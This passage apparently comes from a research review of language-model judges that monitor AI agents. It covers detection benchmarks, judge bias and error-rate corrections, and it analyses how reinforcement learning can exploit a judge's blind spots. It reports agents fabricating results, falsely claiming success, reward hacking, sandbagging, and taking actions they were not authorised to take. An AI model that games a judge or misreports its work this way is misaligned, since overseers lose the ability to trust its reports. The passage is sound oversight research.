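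Training can transfer between more closely related datasets, though not dependably. Quan and colleagues trained a small judge on five of six reward-hacking datasets and tested it on the sixth, holding out each dataset in turn. The judge's AUROC rose on five of the held-out datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other, where training made it worse at telling hacks from clean responses.

### Detecting a fault and locating it

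A judge can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking judges whether a transcript contains a dangerous fault and, separately, where the fault is. Its 596 transcripts average 24 steps and involve no attack or malicious request. In one, an agent looks up hotel addresses and one lookup fails. The agent makes up the missing address and reports that it retrieved them all.

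The researchers created most of the faulty transcripts by inserting one to three faults into safe ones and revising the text to fit. Three people reviewed 1,147 candidates, and the researchers kept only transcripts that all three accepted. The reviewers were unanimous on 71% of the candidates, so this rule removed many debatable cases and probably made the benchmark easier than a natural mixture of transcripts would be.

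Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best automated judge at identifying unsafe transcripts. Its published scores on the 536 synthetic transcripts imply that it missed about 12.5% of the 400 unsafe ones and flagged about 24% of the 136 safe ones. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 missed about 14.5% of the unsafe transcripts and flagged about 40% of the safe ones. People trained on the guidelines missed about 6% and flagged about 11%.

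Locating the faults was much harder. Judges had to name the type of each fault, from a list of 12, and place it within three steps of the correct position. Wang and colleagues scored them with F1, which is high only when a judge finds most of the real faults and most of the faults it reports are real. Sonnet 4.6 scored 36 out of 100 and no judge scored above 38, while people scored 73. When the type was ignored, Sonnet 4.6 scored 58 and people scored 90. Many correct verdicts therefore came with a wrong or incomplete account of what had happened, which could easily mislead a developer who checks flags by reading the judge's explanation.

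Judges also seem to depend on what happens after a fault. Wang and colleagues cut off each faulty transcript just after its first fault and mixed these shortened transcripts with an equal number of safe beginnings. On this set, the published scores imply miss rates of about 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.5. In the full transcripts, later steps could reveal the damage or contain a second fault. A judge that catches a fault in a full transcript might miss it if the episode ended before the consequences appeared.

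Newer models still have trouble locating misbehavior in very long episodes. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, collected 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, each containing at least one reward hack. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The hack occurred naturally in 41 transcripts, and in the other 128 a model inserted it and adjusted the later output to match.

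Claude Opus 5, the best judge, found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and 70% of the commands it reported were correct. Its F1 was 65, compared with 52 for the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53, and GPT-5.5 scored 51. These scores are not miss rates for whole episodes, because a judge could identify the wrong command and still correctly flag the transcript. The benchmark contains no clean episodes, so it can't measure how often a judge would flag one.

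### Missing evidence and misleading cues

Some transcripts don't contain enough information for a correct verdict. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which a judge saw an agent's task, its transcript and the official result, but no record of how the system had arrived at that result. On a small sample of hacking and legitimate runs, the judge was right 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

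The paper attributes this to a lack of evidence in the transcript, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a judge with no useful information would flag both kinds of run at about the same rate. This one flagged legitimate runs almost twice as often as hacks, so something in the transcripts misled it. Failed attempts at cheating may have been the cause. The labels in *BenchShield* draw on records of whether an attempt affected the reward, while METR labels a run as misbehavior even if the attempt fails. A judge using METR's definition would raise many false alarms if *BenchShield* counted failed attempts as legitimate.

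In other cases, the text contains useful clues that judges overlook. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that announce success when the final state of the software shows that they failed. In some settings, agents did this in 45–48% of failures. Language-model judges were poor at catching these false claims. When people reviewed the same number of flagged transcripts from each method, a simple word-frequency classifier found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge.

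The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labeled transcripts from the same environments, although the test tasks were new. It may also have learned little more than the phrases these agents use when they fail. It could still be useful for sorting existing transcripts, but a model trained to avoid being flagged might only need to change its wording.

Judges can also miss hacks because of what the user or the agent says in the transcript. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, the paper that introduced TRACE, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) read 34 transcripts for each judge to find out why it made mistakes. Judges often missed a hack when the user had accepted the work. They also tended to miss it when the agent openly admitted some other shortcoming, such as inefficient code, apparently because they took candor as a sign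 of good faith. The first pattern could be a particular problem in generated episodes, where the auditor plays the user, because an auditor that thanks the target model for its work might make the judge less likely to flag a hack.

The same paper reports that the three best judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of clean transcripts. Each judge's own false alarm rate is at least that high, because it also includes any clean transcripts that the judge flagged but at least one of the others passed.

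Some false alarms come from the user's request rather than the target model's behavior. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes episodes in which a user asks for something harmful and the model is about to refuse. Judges flagged a large share of these episodes. If a developer penalized the model for those flags, the model would lose reward in episodes where it was about to correctly refuse.

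### Why judges of adversarial tests did little better than chance

In adversarial safety tests, researchers try to get a model to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and judges usually decide whether an attempt succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, compares such judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, four judges averaged less than 60% accuracy. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. One judge's AUROC on one target model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

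These results are much worse than the AUROC of 0.96 on MALT because the data are very different. The auditors asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had called harmful, and people considered 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. This selection removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge and by far the most common. The four other judges therefore had to distinguish the first judge's correct flags from its false alarms. They would have been much more accurate on an unfiltered sample.

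The attacks also tend to collect judge errors. Some of them generate many responses and keep the one that a judge rates as most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N harmless responses is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response, so a persistent attack can appear effective without producing anything harmful. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses, if its errors are independent. One method in the audit could make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the auditors corrected for false alarms.

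The judges were specialized safety classifiers, one built on the 2023 model Llama 2, and the audit did not test current general-purpose models. The human labels may also have put the judges at a disadvantage. Raters counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its information was wrong and useless. A judge that looked for usable harmful content would disagree with the raters on such responses even if it applied its own criterion correctly.

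The audit therefore doesn't show that judges are unreliable on ordinary episodes. It matters for training because of the selection effect. Just as an attack that keeps whatever a judge flags accumulates false alarms, training that penalizes flagged behavior would tend to accumulate misses, because the episodes that escape the penalty include those the judge wrongly passes. Adding more judges may not solve this, since for several kinds of request in the audit, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

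### Planted and unprompted misbehavior

Another way to obtain known labels is to create a model organism, a model deliberately given a bad behavior to test whether researchers' methods detect it. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten of these. A system prompt told each one to display a quirk, such as forming inappropriate emotional bonds with users. The researchers hid this prompt from the auditor and the judge, and generated 50 episodes with each prompted model and 50 with the ordinary version.

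Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so it was not a valid baseline for that quirk and Bloom had no difference to detect.

A judge can pass this test with much less accuracy than it would need to label individual episodes. Suppose an altered model shows its quirk in 90% of episodes and the ordinary model in 5%, and the judge misses 40% of the episodes with the quirk and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. It would flag 55% of the altered model's episodes and 12.5% of the ordinary model's, so the two models would still be easy to tell apart. The result also depends on the auditor. For one quirk, an exaggerated peppiness, the gap between the models' average scores was about six points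 with most auditors but only one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations.

Behavior that a model was instructed to show is probably easier to catch than behavior that arises by itself. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares the two in seven reasoning models. When an explicit instruction caused the behavior, judges detected it fairly well even if the model was also told to hide the reason, because the instructions appeared in its reasoning. Judges were less reliable when something in the context influenced the model without telling it what to do. METR's sandbagging examples are all of the easier, instructed kind, and all come from one model.

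Natural examples avoid this problem, but they include only the hacks that someone has found. METR's search could easily have missed a hack that earned an ordinary score and used none of its search terms. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for their natural hacks, so any that the model overlooked are absent from the benchmark on which they later tested that same model. Suppose a set of runs contains 200 hacks, and researchers find only the 100 most conspicuous. If a judge catches 87 of those and 30 of the others, its measured miss rate is 13%, but its true miss rate is 41.5%.

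It may be impossible to detect sandbagging from single transcripts. METR points out that a skilled sandbagger could imitate a weaker model, and that detecting this might require comparing the model's performance across many tasks. METR therefore considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. A poor result is easier to interpret, since a judge that misses sabotage stated in the target model's own reasoning is unlikely to notice subtler sabotage.

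## How verdicts change with the judge model and its instructions

Researchers can also test judges by keeping the episodes fixed and changing only the judge or its instructions. In these experiments, a judge usually gives the same verdict when rerun on an episode, but changing the judge or the rubric often changes the verdict.

### Consistency and correctness

Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially when judging self-preservation or unfaithful reasoning. Turning off its extended reasoning increased the variation.

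A judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) collected 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change records in a database. The benchmark's scoring mainly compares the final state of the database with the correct one. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each conversation and its tool calls twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%.

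The judge passed almost every episode, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. It failed only 17 of the episodes that the benchmark passed. A judge that passed every episode would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, nearly as often as this judge did. The judge's agreement with itself is also unimpressive, because two random verdicts at its pass rate would match about 90% of the time.

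The benchmark's scoring has errors too, so Im and a colleague labeled by hand whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 episodes. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels matched the benchmark in 82% of episodes and the judge in 58%. The same figures imply that the judge missed about 92% of the mishandled episodes. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode.

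Scoring a transcript several times and averaging the results removes only random error. Suppose a judge's scores for some kind of episode are off by a fixed amount b, plus random noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of an average of n scores is

b² + σ²/n

Collecting more scores shrinks the second term but not the first. Majority voting has the same limit. If a judge has an independent 20% chance of error each time it labels a transcript, the majority of five labels will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If it mislabels the same 20% of transcripts every time, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. Im's judge was much closer to the second case, so running it again would have helped very little.

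### Differences in severity

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 judges on 2,904 transcripts. Apollo, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, used a model to insert failures into real coding sessions. The failures included exposed passwords, unauthorized deletions and ignored instructions. Apollo told each judge which type of failure to look for and asked for a severity rating from 1 to 10.

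The table shows how judges scored two of the episodes. In the first column, an agent that was asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

| Judge | Unauthorized production run | Public website token |
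|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 identified the unauthorized run but gave it little weight because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. Claude models often made allowances like this, particularly for work that looked local or internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made the fewest. At Bloom's cut-off of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both episodes and Opus 4.8 would flag neither. Yet both models were among the best judges in the test, each with a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the reference scores.

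The reference scores also came from language models, which worked in several stages and knew what the inserted failure was. Apollo Research adjusted this process until the results matched its staff's judgment in 99 of 100 cases. The comparison is therefore reliable evidence that judges differ in severity, but weaker evidence about which of them is right.

On some tasks, the choice of judge hardly matters because all the judges fail in the same way. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) tested six judges on agents' plans for calling software tools. The judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four qualities, such as choosing the right tools and putting the calls in the right order, and a program computed the correct scores. The paper reports that on the hardest requests, when the judges had no reference answer, their agreement with the program stayed between 77% and 82% regardless of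 the judge's size.

The detailed results vary more, with agreement of 83–85% for plans written by Llama 3.3 70B and 69–73% for plans written by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B. The judges differed little within each group, so agreement depended more on which model wrote the plan than on which model judged it. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they told judges to give full marks by default. A judge that always gave full marks would have an agreement score equal to the plans' true average score, however capable the judge was.

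Verma and colleagues tested this by changing the default to half marks. Agreement rose by 5.6 points for the weakest plan-writing model but by no more than one point for the three strongest. They conclude that the difficulty of the task is the main limit on agreement when capable models write the plans. Whether or not they are right, a developer could not have raised these scores much by paying for a larger judge.

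### Replacing a judge

Developers regularly replace judges as new models come out, often without changing the cut-off. Suppose a judge's scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off flags 5% of episodes. If a new judge scores everything 0.3 standard deviations lower, the same cut-off flags only 2.6%. The reported rate of misbehavior would fall by almost half, even though the target model had not changed.

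In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test proposals, but on a larger pool the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The change from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 did more damage. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% changed. The final score was no longer informative, but the defects the model listed still helped separate good proposals from flawed ones. It also still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a developer who read a few of them might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model could still tell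 good work from bad on code reviews.

The right response to a new judge depends on how its scores differ from the old judge's. If it ranks items the same way but scores them all higher or lower, the developer can convert the old scores to the new scale. If the ranking has changed, conversion won't work and the developer must rescore the old items. If the new judge gives most items the same score, the developer should not use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose distinguishing these cases with about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples before the new judge scores anything important. They studied research proposals, so the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to misaligned behavior, but the test would work the same way with labeled episodes.

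### Whether judges follow the rubric

Rewriting a judge's instructions changes its standard only if the judge follows them. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to label user requests as safe or unsafe. The judges were about equally accurate with and without a written policy, probably because the policy resembled the standards they had learned in training. The researchers then tried altered policies, including one that classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

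Most judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not conflict with their training. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, they correctly labeled nearly all of a set of sports-related requests. Some, including the Claude models, still mislabeled 15–45% of requests that were dangerous by ordinary standards but unrelated to sports. Alloula and colleagues also described the altered policies as a sorting task that used two neutral categories, "1" and "2", and did not mention safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had under the safety wording. They had evidently understood the policies, but the word "unsafe" seems to have made them return to their usual standard.

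This could cause errors in generated episodes with unusual rules. For example, a judge might flag an agent for guessing passwords in a security exercise even though the rubric permits it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar problem when it reversed a criterion in rubrics for medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. The judge failed to reverse its verdict in 68% of cases for one model's responses and 83% for another's.

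Changing the policy affected judges' verdicts much more in a test on agent transcripts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, and four small judges changed 32–71% of their verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction. But half of the agent episodes sampled from the main dataset were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full dataset, and a change in strictness should matter most for ambiguous episodes. The judges may also have been less predisposed toward particular verdicts on agents' actions than on self-harm or sexual content.

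Weng and colleagues also rewrote policies without changing their meaning, for instance by moving the exceptions to the beginning. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the changes that occurred when a judge reread the same prompt. The paper describes this effect as comparable to the judges' response to real policy changes, but its own figures show that the judges responded much less to the rewrites. The effect is still large enough to distort a comparison between two models if a developer edits the rubric between evaluating them. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no effect from the rewrites beyond its ordinary variation.

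More information in the prompt does not reliably produce better verdicts. Im gave judges the customer-service policy and tested them on 11 hand-labeled episodes in which the agent had made a database change it should not have made, and 55 in which it had done everything correctly.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
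| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it failed 73% of the correct episodes as well as catching every forbidden change. A developer who tested this judge only on known violations would see a perfect score and miss the false positives.

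Giving a judge a reference answer can also make it less accurate. In *AgentJudgeBench*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored plans less accurately when shown the correct sequence of tool calls, because they penalized plans that reached the same result in a different order. On hard requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally badly when given the answer to a different request, which suggests that the presence of a reference affected its scores more than the content did.

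Breaking a rubric into separate, defined criteria sometimes helped. For one judge, it raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. For another, assessing a weaker model's plans, it raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Letting one judge reason before answering changed its agreement by no more than 0.3 points. In Apollo's test, extended reasoning noticeably improved small judges but barely changed the strongest, perhaps because every judge already had to write a structured justification.

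### Judges that favor their own family

In Bloom's published benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 judged 16 models, including other Claude models. If judges are lenient toward models from their own developer, such comparisons will be biased.

A judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to mismeasure. A Qwen judge may often prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared pairs of answers written by those families. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looked unbiased. They then compared the support each family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three judges. By this measure, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points, and the average over the four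 families was 6.7 points.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to it, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. Answer order produced a much larger bias in the same experiment. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

Evidence from conversations with agents is mixed on whether judges favor their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of four judges gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family. Differences in quality alone can't explain this, because each judge had a different favorite. GPT-5 showed the smallest effect. *GAUGE* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rated all agents more generously than GPT-5.5 did, and that the gap was 0.75 points wider on a 7-point scale for Claude agents. That comparison can't show which judge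 was biased, since GPT-5.5 might have been unusually hard on Claude agents. The two judges still ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.92.

Other studies found little or no evidence of family bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong sign that frontier judges were more lenient toward models from their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found an effect close to zero for all three families tested after controlling for human scores and question difficulty. Family bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task. None of these tests measured it on deception or sabotage, so a developer comparing its own models with a competitor's has good reason to repeat the scoring with a judge from another company.

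A related bias appears when a model reviews its own work within the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches for correctness. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, and 0.92 when it rated the patch in its next reply. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch had little effect.

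Developers can avoid most of this problem by giving the judge a fresh context, as Bloom and Petri do. But an ordinary validation test could easily miss it, because the same prompt formats again achieved an AUROC of 0.99 when the patches came from another model. A developer who tested a self-reviewing model only on stored examples from other sources would overestimate its accuracy on its own output.

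### Panels of judges

Using several judges can cancel out their individual biases, but only where those biases differ. A common way to express this is the effective number of independent judges in a panel of n:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The effective number of judges equals the actual number when ρ is 0 and falls to one when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many similar judges the developer adds.

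*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

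Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with a known better answer. The three models come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on a general dataset and 0.60 on a safety dataset. By the formula, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) made the errors more independent but did not always improve the verdicts. A mixed panel of 11 judges was less accurate than the three strong judges on the general dataset (91.5% compared with 93.3%) but more accurate on the safety dataset (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

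Apollo's results are more favorable to panels. Averaging the scores of different models worked better than scoring repeatedly with one model, and the best combinations always included models from different companies. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging helps here because some judges are too harsh and others too lenient. But the gain was small, from a rank correlation of 0.90 for the best single judge to 0.92 for the best three. Apollo chose the best combinations on the same data it used to evaluate them, and the reference scores came from several models, which may have favored panels.

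An independent check may have to come from something other than another language model. Im also tried a simple rule that compared whether a task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two of the 55 correct episodes. But someone must specify in advance whether each task calls for a change. The rule also doesn't check whether the change was the right one, so it passed all 25 labeled episodes in which the agent made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong.

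## What judge errors do to measured rates and to training incentives

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct a reported rate of misbehavior, much as epidemiologists correct for an imperfect medical test. In training, the same error rates help determine whether misbehavior earns more reward than good behavior. Both calculations will be wrong if the error rates change, and training can change them even if the judge stays the same.

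### Flagged rates and true rates

When misbehavior is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the judge is good. Suppose 1% of 10,000 episodes contain misbehavior, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 misbehaving episodes and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. A developer who reported the flagged rate of 5.85% as the rate of misbehavior would overstate it almost sixfold.

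The standard correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. For a judge, the flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

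true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. Statisticians call the denominator Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags the same share of clean and misbehaving episodes. When J is 0, the correction is impossible because the flagged rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

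*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to language-model judges and shows that uncorrected rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the judge in the example, the two errors cancel at a true rate of one third. The judge could therefore overestimate misbehavior in ordinary use and underestimate it on a benchmark designed to provoke it.

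### Estimating the error rates from labeled episodes

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate, researchers need a sample that both people and the judge have labeled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this approach for a classifier that compared comments from different reviewers of scientific papers. The classifier correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers used these figures to correct the classifier's results on 65,704 pairs.

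With so few labels, the error rates are uncertain. Three false alarms in 94 cases are consistent with an underlying false alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. To account for this, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the two error rates. They reported the range that contained the middle 95% of results.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

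[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n episodes, t is the corrected rate, a is the false alarm rate and s is the sensitivity. The labeled sample contains m₀ clean episodes and m₁ misbehaving ones. If the developer in the first example had estimated the error rates from 100 episodes of each type, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points, more than twice the 1% rate being estimated. Nearly all of this error comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate. To reduce it to half a percentage point, people would have to label about 3,700 clean episodes.

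For rare misbehavior, labeling a random sample by hand can be better than using the judge. With 200 random episodes and a true rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used this way. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both clean and misbehaving episodes is more precise only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies met the condition for being more precise, although one did on an easier benchmark.

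Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

estimated rate = human-labeled rate + λ × (flagged rate on all episodes − flagged rate on the labeled sample)

The PPI++ weight λ shrinks toward zero when the judge is uninformative, so a bad judge does little damage to the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the Rogan–Gladen correction for language-model judges. It also found PPI++ more precise, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. But PPI++ needs labeled episodes from the model under evaluation. Rogan–Gladen can in principle reuse one set of error rates for many models, which saves labeling but is riskier.

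### When the error rates change

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the true rate changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable when the judge and its instructions are unchanged, but error rates also depend on what the judge is reading.

Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (J = 0.38) than for Gemma (J = 0.09). Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction, which used one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The error grew because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly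 put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

Training also, in effect, turns a policy into a different model. Suppose 20% of the policy's episodes contain misbehavior before and after training, and the judge's false alarm rate stays at 5%, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 30%. The flagged rate drops from 22% to 10%. Correcting the new flagged rate with the old error rates gives (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 5.9%. Training would appear to have removed about 70% of the misbehavior when it had removed none. The new error rates would give the correct 20%, but the developer can learn them only by labeling episodes from the trained policy, including some that the judge passed.

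*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, the automatic checkers that supply rewards in training. One verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. The comparison did not involve training against the verifier, so it shows only that a change of model can be enough to lower sensitivity this much.

In the extreme case, the judge flags nothing, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes for a batch of conversations with agents that carry out transactions for customers. The corrected rate is then zero or negative whatever the true rate, so the correction is useless. A nonzero flagged rate from a judge with low sensitivity is sure to be an undercount only if false alarms are rare, although the paper says it must always be one. With a true rate of 1%, a judge with 20% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate would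 flag about 5% of episodes.

### When misbehavior pays

Economists have long studied how errors in court affect people's incentives to break the law, and their reasoning carries over to a judge whose flags reduce a policy's reward. Let G be the extra reward from misbehaving and P the penalty for a flag. On average, a misbehaving episode gains G and loses P × sensitivity. A clean episode loses P × false alarm rate, because the judge sometimes flags it anyway. Misbehavior therefore pays when

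G > P × (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the equivalent condition for a person deciding whether to commit an offense. They credit the economist Ivan Png with pointing out that both types of error weaken deterrence. Missed offenses make punishment less likely, and false alarms leave people with less to lose by offending, since they may be punished anyway. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) observe that the standard theory implies that convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one.

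The inequality contains J again. With a penalty of 2 and the original judge (J = 0.85), misbehavior raises the policy's expected reward only if it gains more than 1.7 before the penalty. If sensitivity falls to 30%, J is 0.25 and any gain above 0.5 is enough. The developer could increase the penalty, just as a government can make up for a low chance of detection with heavier fines, but each false alarm would then take away more reward too. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities, and a policy that loses reward whenever it handles passwords might similarly learn to avoid legitimate tasks that require them.

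Dropping flagged episodes from the update deters misbehavior less than penalizing them does. Caught attempts then have no effect on the policy, while missed ones are still rewarded and become more probable. With a judge sensitivity of 90%, misbehavior that increases reward would still spread, at first about a tenth as fast as with no judge.

### Random errors and blind spots

The inequality uses one average sensitivity for all misbehavior, which can hide a profitable exception. Suppose a coding agent can misbehave in ten equally common ways, one of which is to report tests that it never ran. Two judges both have a sensitivity of 90% and never raise false alarms. One misses a random tenth of all misbehavior. The other catches everything except false test reports, which it always misses. With G = 1 and P = 2, the average rewards are:

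| Strategy | Judge with random errors | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 0 |
| False test reports | −0.8 | +1 |
| Each of the other nine kinds | −0.8 | −1 |
| Average over all ten kinds | −0.8 | −0.8 |

These judges would look the same in a validation test that reported only average sensitivity, but only the second judge lets the policy increase its reward by misbehaving. Raising the penalty to 10 would not help, because that judge never applies it to false test reports. If the judge also raised false alarms on honest work, a higher penalty would further increase the advantage of false reports over honest work.

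*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an error as random if, once the correct label is known, nothing else about the task or the response helps predict it. A systematic error depends on the task or the response, for example on a particular word or format. A judge that repeats its verdicts could still make errors that are close to random in this sense, if those errors depend on incidental details that the policy can't learn to control.

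### How reinforcement learning finds a blind spot

Reinforcement learning can find a judge's blind spot by trial and error. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each receives a reward. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then updates the policy to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

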